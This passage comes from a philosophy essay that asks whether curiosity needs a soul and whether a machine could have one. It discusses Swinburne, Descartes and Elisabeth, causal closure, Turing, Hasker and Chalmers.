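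He admits that he can't prove he has a soul or explain how it interacts with his brain. Like Descartes and the Nyāya philosophers, he thinks that desire requires both a soul and a body. So hardly any of these writers hold claim B as it stands. But the objection needs only the weaker claim that nothing can wish to know without a soul, even if the brain is also involved.

### Half a brain each

The Oxford philosopher Richard Swinburne has given some of the best-known modern arguments for souls. In one, surgeons move the left half of your brain into one body and the right half into another. Both people wake up with some of your memories and much of your character. They can't both be you, because they are two different people. Swinburne argues that you might be either of them or neither, and that even someone who knew every physical fact and everything both people remembered couldn't work out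 which. He concludes that being you depends on something else, your soul.

Many philosophers reply that there is no further fact to know. On their view, asking which person is really you is like asking which of two clubs is the original after the members split up. Even if Swinburne is right, both patients would probably be very curious about what had happened to them, and his argument doesn't explain why. His argument is about what makes you the same person over time, so it supports claim A but not even the weaker version of B.

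### Elisabeth's question

In May 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia wrote to Descartes to ask how a soul can move a body. She argued that one thing moves another by pushing it, which depends on contact or on the shape of the first thing's surface. But Descartes had said that the soul takes up no space, so it has no surface and apparently can't touch anything.

Descartes replied that people think of weight as moving a stone downwards without imagining one surface pushing another, and that they can think of the soul as moving the body in a similar way. But Elisabeth wrote back that she found it easier to believe that the soul is material than that an immaterial thing could move a body.

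Her question is less damaging now. Physicists no longer think that all causes work by pushing, and David Hume argued in the 18th century that even with billiard balls we see only that one event regularly follows another. A dualist can therefore say that a basic law of nature connects wishes with movements. The harder question is whether physical causes already fully explain those movements, which would leave no role for such a law.

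Many philosophers think that it doesn't, because of causal closure, the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Applied to a curious child, the argument goes like this:

1. The movement of the child's hand towards the box has a sufficient physical cause.
2. The child's wish to know what is in the box also causes the movement.
3. The movement doesn't have two separate causes, each of which would have been enough by itself.
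4. So the wish is physical, or at least part of the physical cause.

The main evidence for causal closure is that physiologists have traced the activity of nerves and muscles to ordinary electrical and chemical causes and have found no special force. The evidence is strong but incomplete, since nobody has followed every neuron in a child reaching for a box.

Some critics also object that a soul acting on the brain would break the law of conservation of energy. Dualists reply that the law applies only to systems that nothing outside affects, so applying it to the brain assumes that no soul acts on it. This is a good reply, but it doesn't explain why physiologists have never noticed the soul's influence. Other dualists suggest that the soul influences events that quantum physics leaves to chance. But if it did so regularly, the outcomes should no longer match the probabilities that quantum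 physics predicts.

A dualist could instead give up the second step and say that the wish has no effects. T. H. Huxley, a Victorian biologist, compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam engine, which does nothing to drive the engine. But if the soul has no effect on the hand, the brain and body alone explain why the child opens the box and why she loses interest afterwards. Functional curiosity then needs no soul, and only felt curiosity is left for the soul to explain.

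If causal closure is false and the soul moves the hand, the objection covers functional curiosity too, but it becomes testable. A perfect emulation of the child's brain would lack the soul's influence, so it should behave differently from the child. It might recognize the box as new and never reach for it. Nobody can run this experiment yet. Shiu's model of a fly's brain predicted feeding well without including a soul, but Descartes would have expected this because he thought animals had no immaterial souls.

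### The violinist and the violin

Researchers can make monkeys seek out fewer new things by switching off a small region of the brain, which suggests that the brain produces the desire for novelty. Dualists traditionally answer that the brain is the soul's instrument, so damaging it can limit what the soul does without damaging the soul itself. Swinburne compares the soul to a light bulb and the brain to its socket. A broken socket stops the bulb from shining, even though the light comes from the bulb.

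This answer explains why brain damage can stop people from acting on their wishes. It explains less well how a change to the brain can create a wish. Plucking a violin's strings doesn't usually make the violinist want to play, so if the brain is the soul's instrument, we wouldn't expect changing the brain to give the soul new wishes. But in 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported that some patients who were awake during brain surgery said they wanted to move a hand, arm or foot when surgeons stimulated part of their parietal cortex. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease that imitate dopamine also give certain patients a strong urge to gamble.

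Swinburne can accept these findings, because he doesn't think that people choose their desires. In his view, the brain causes many desires, and the soul has them and decides whether to act on them. This resembles the Slashdot reader's idea that the soul is the part of a person that can interrupt automatic routines. The position is reasonable, but it means that the soul's own contribution is to decide what to do with the wish to know, rather than to produce that wish.

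If the brain is an instrument that the soul uses, the soul might be able to use a different one, as a violinist can play more than one violin. Anyone who wants to rule out curious machines also has to explain why a soul couldn't use a computer.

### Mansions for souls

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing considered the objection that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to men and women but not to animals or machines. He didn't accept any of this, but he answered it in religious terms. The objection seemed to him to limit God's power, because surely God could give an elephant a soul if he wished. Turing supposed that God would do so only if the elephant also had a suitably improved brain, and he thought the same could be true of a machine. People who built such a machine would not be stealing God's power any more than parents do when they have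 children, he argued, because both would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

Turing didn't take this argument very seriously, but it works well against anyone who thinks a machine *couldn't* have a soul. It is less effective against someone who thinks God doesn't give souls to machines. It also changes what "programmed" means, because the programmer would supply only the conditions for curiosity, and God would supply the soul that wants to know things. But people who believe God creates each child's soul already think parents play a similar role, and they still say that parents have curious children.

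A similar idea exists in Buddhism, although Buddhists deny that there is a permanent soul. In *Gentle Bridges* (1992), a record of conversations with scientists, the Dalai Lama said he couldn't rule out a stream of consciousness entering a computer if the physical conditions and the karma were right.

The American philosopher William Hasker proposed in *The Emergent Self* (1999) that a brain generates a soul once its matter has the right organization, much as a magnet generates a magnetic field. God therefore doesn't need to add each soul separately. The soul is a new thing with powers of its own, and it can act on the brain. Hasker denies that people are purely physical, so he rejects the first premise of the argument from the brain. But on his theory, a soul appears wherever matter has the right organization, even if that organization didn't develop in a womb.

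Hasker's comparison of the brain with a magnet suggests that an engineer has a better chance than a programmer of producing a soul. A computer simulation of a magnet won't pick up a nail, and a simulated brain might likewise fail to generate a soul. An engineer could succeed by building a device with whatever physical organization matters. Nobody knows what that organization is, so Hasker's theory has the same gap as Searle's.

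Chalmers's dualism is the kind most favourable to programmed curiosity. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he argued that we can coherently imagine a world physically identical to ours in which nobody feels anything. If such a world is possible, the physical facts don't guarantee experience, so experience must be something extra. He thinks consciousness is a non-physical property connected to physical systems by basic laws of nature, not a soul that could leave the body.

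Partly because of his argument about replacing neurons with chips, Chalmers thinks the laws linking physical systems to experience depend only on how a system is organized. He therefore accepts that a computer running the right program would be conscious. If he is right, a program could produce the experience of wanting to know, even though that experience isn't physical.

None of this proves that claim C is false. Someone may believe that no artefact has a soul because their religion teaches it, or because they accept Aquinas's view that an artefact has no nature of its own. But the belief that people have souls doesn't imply that artefacts lack them, since a person can hold it and still wonder whether a robot that turns back to look into a box has a soul too.
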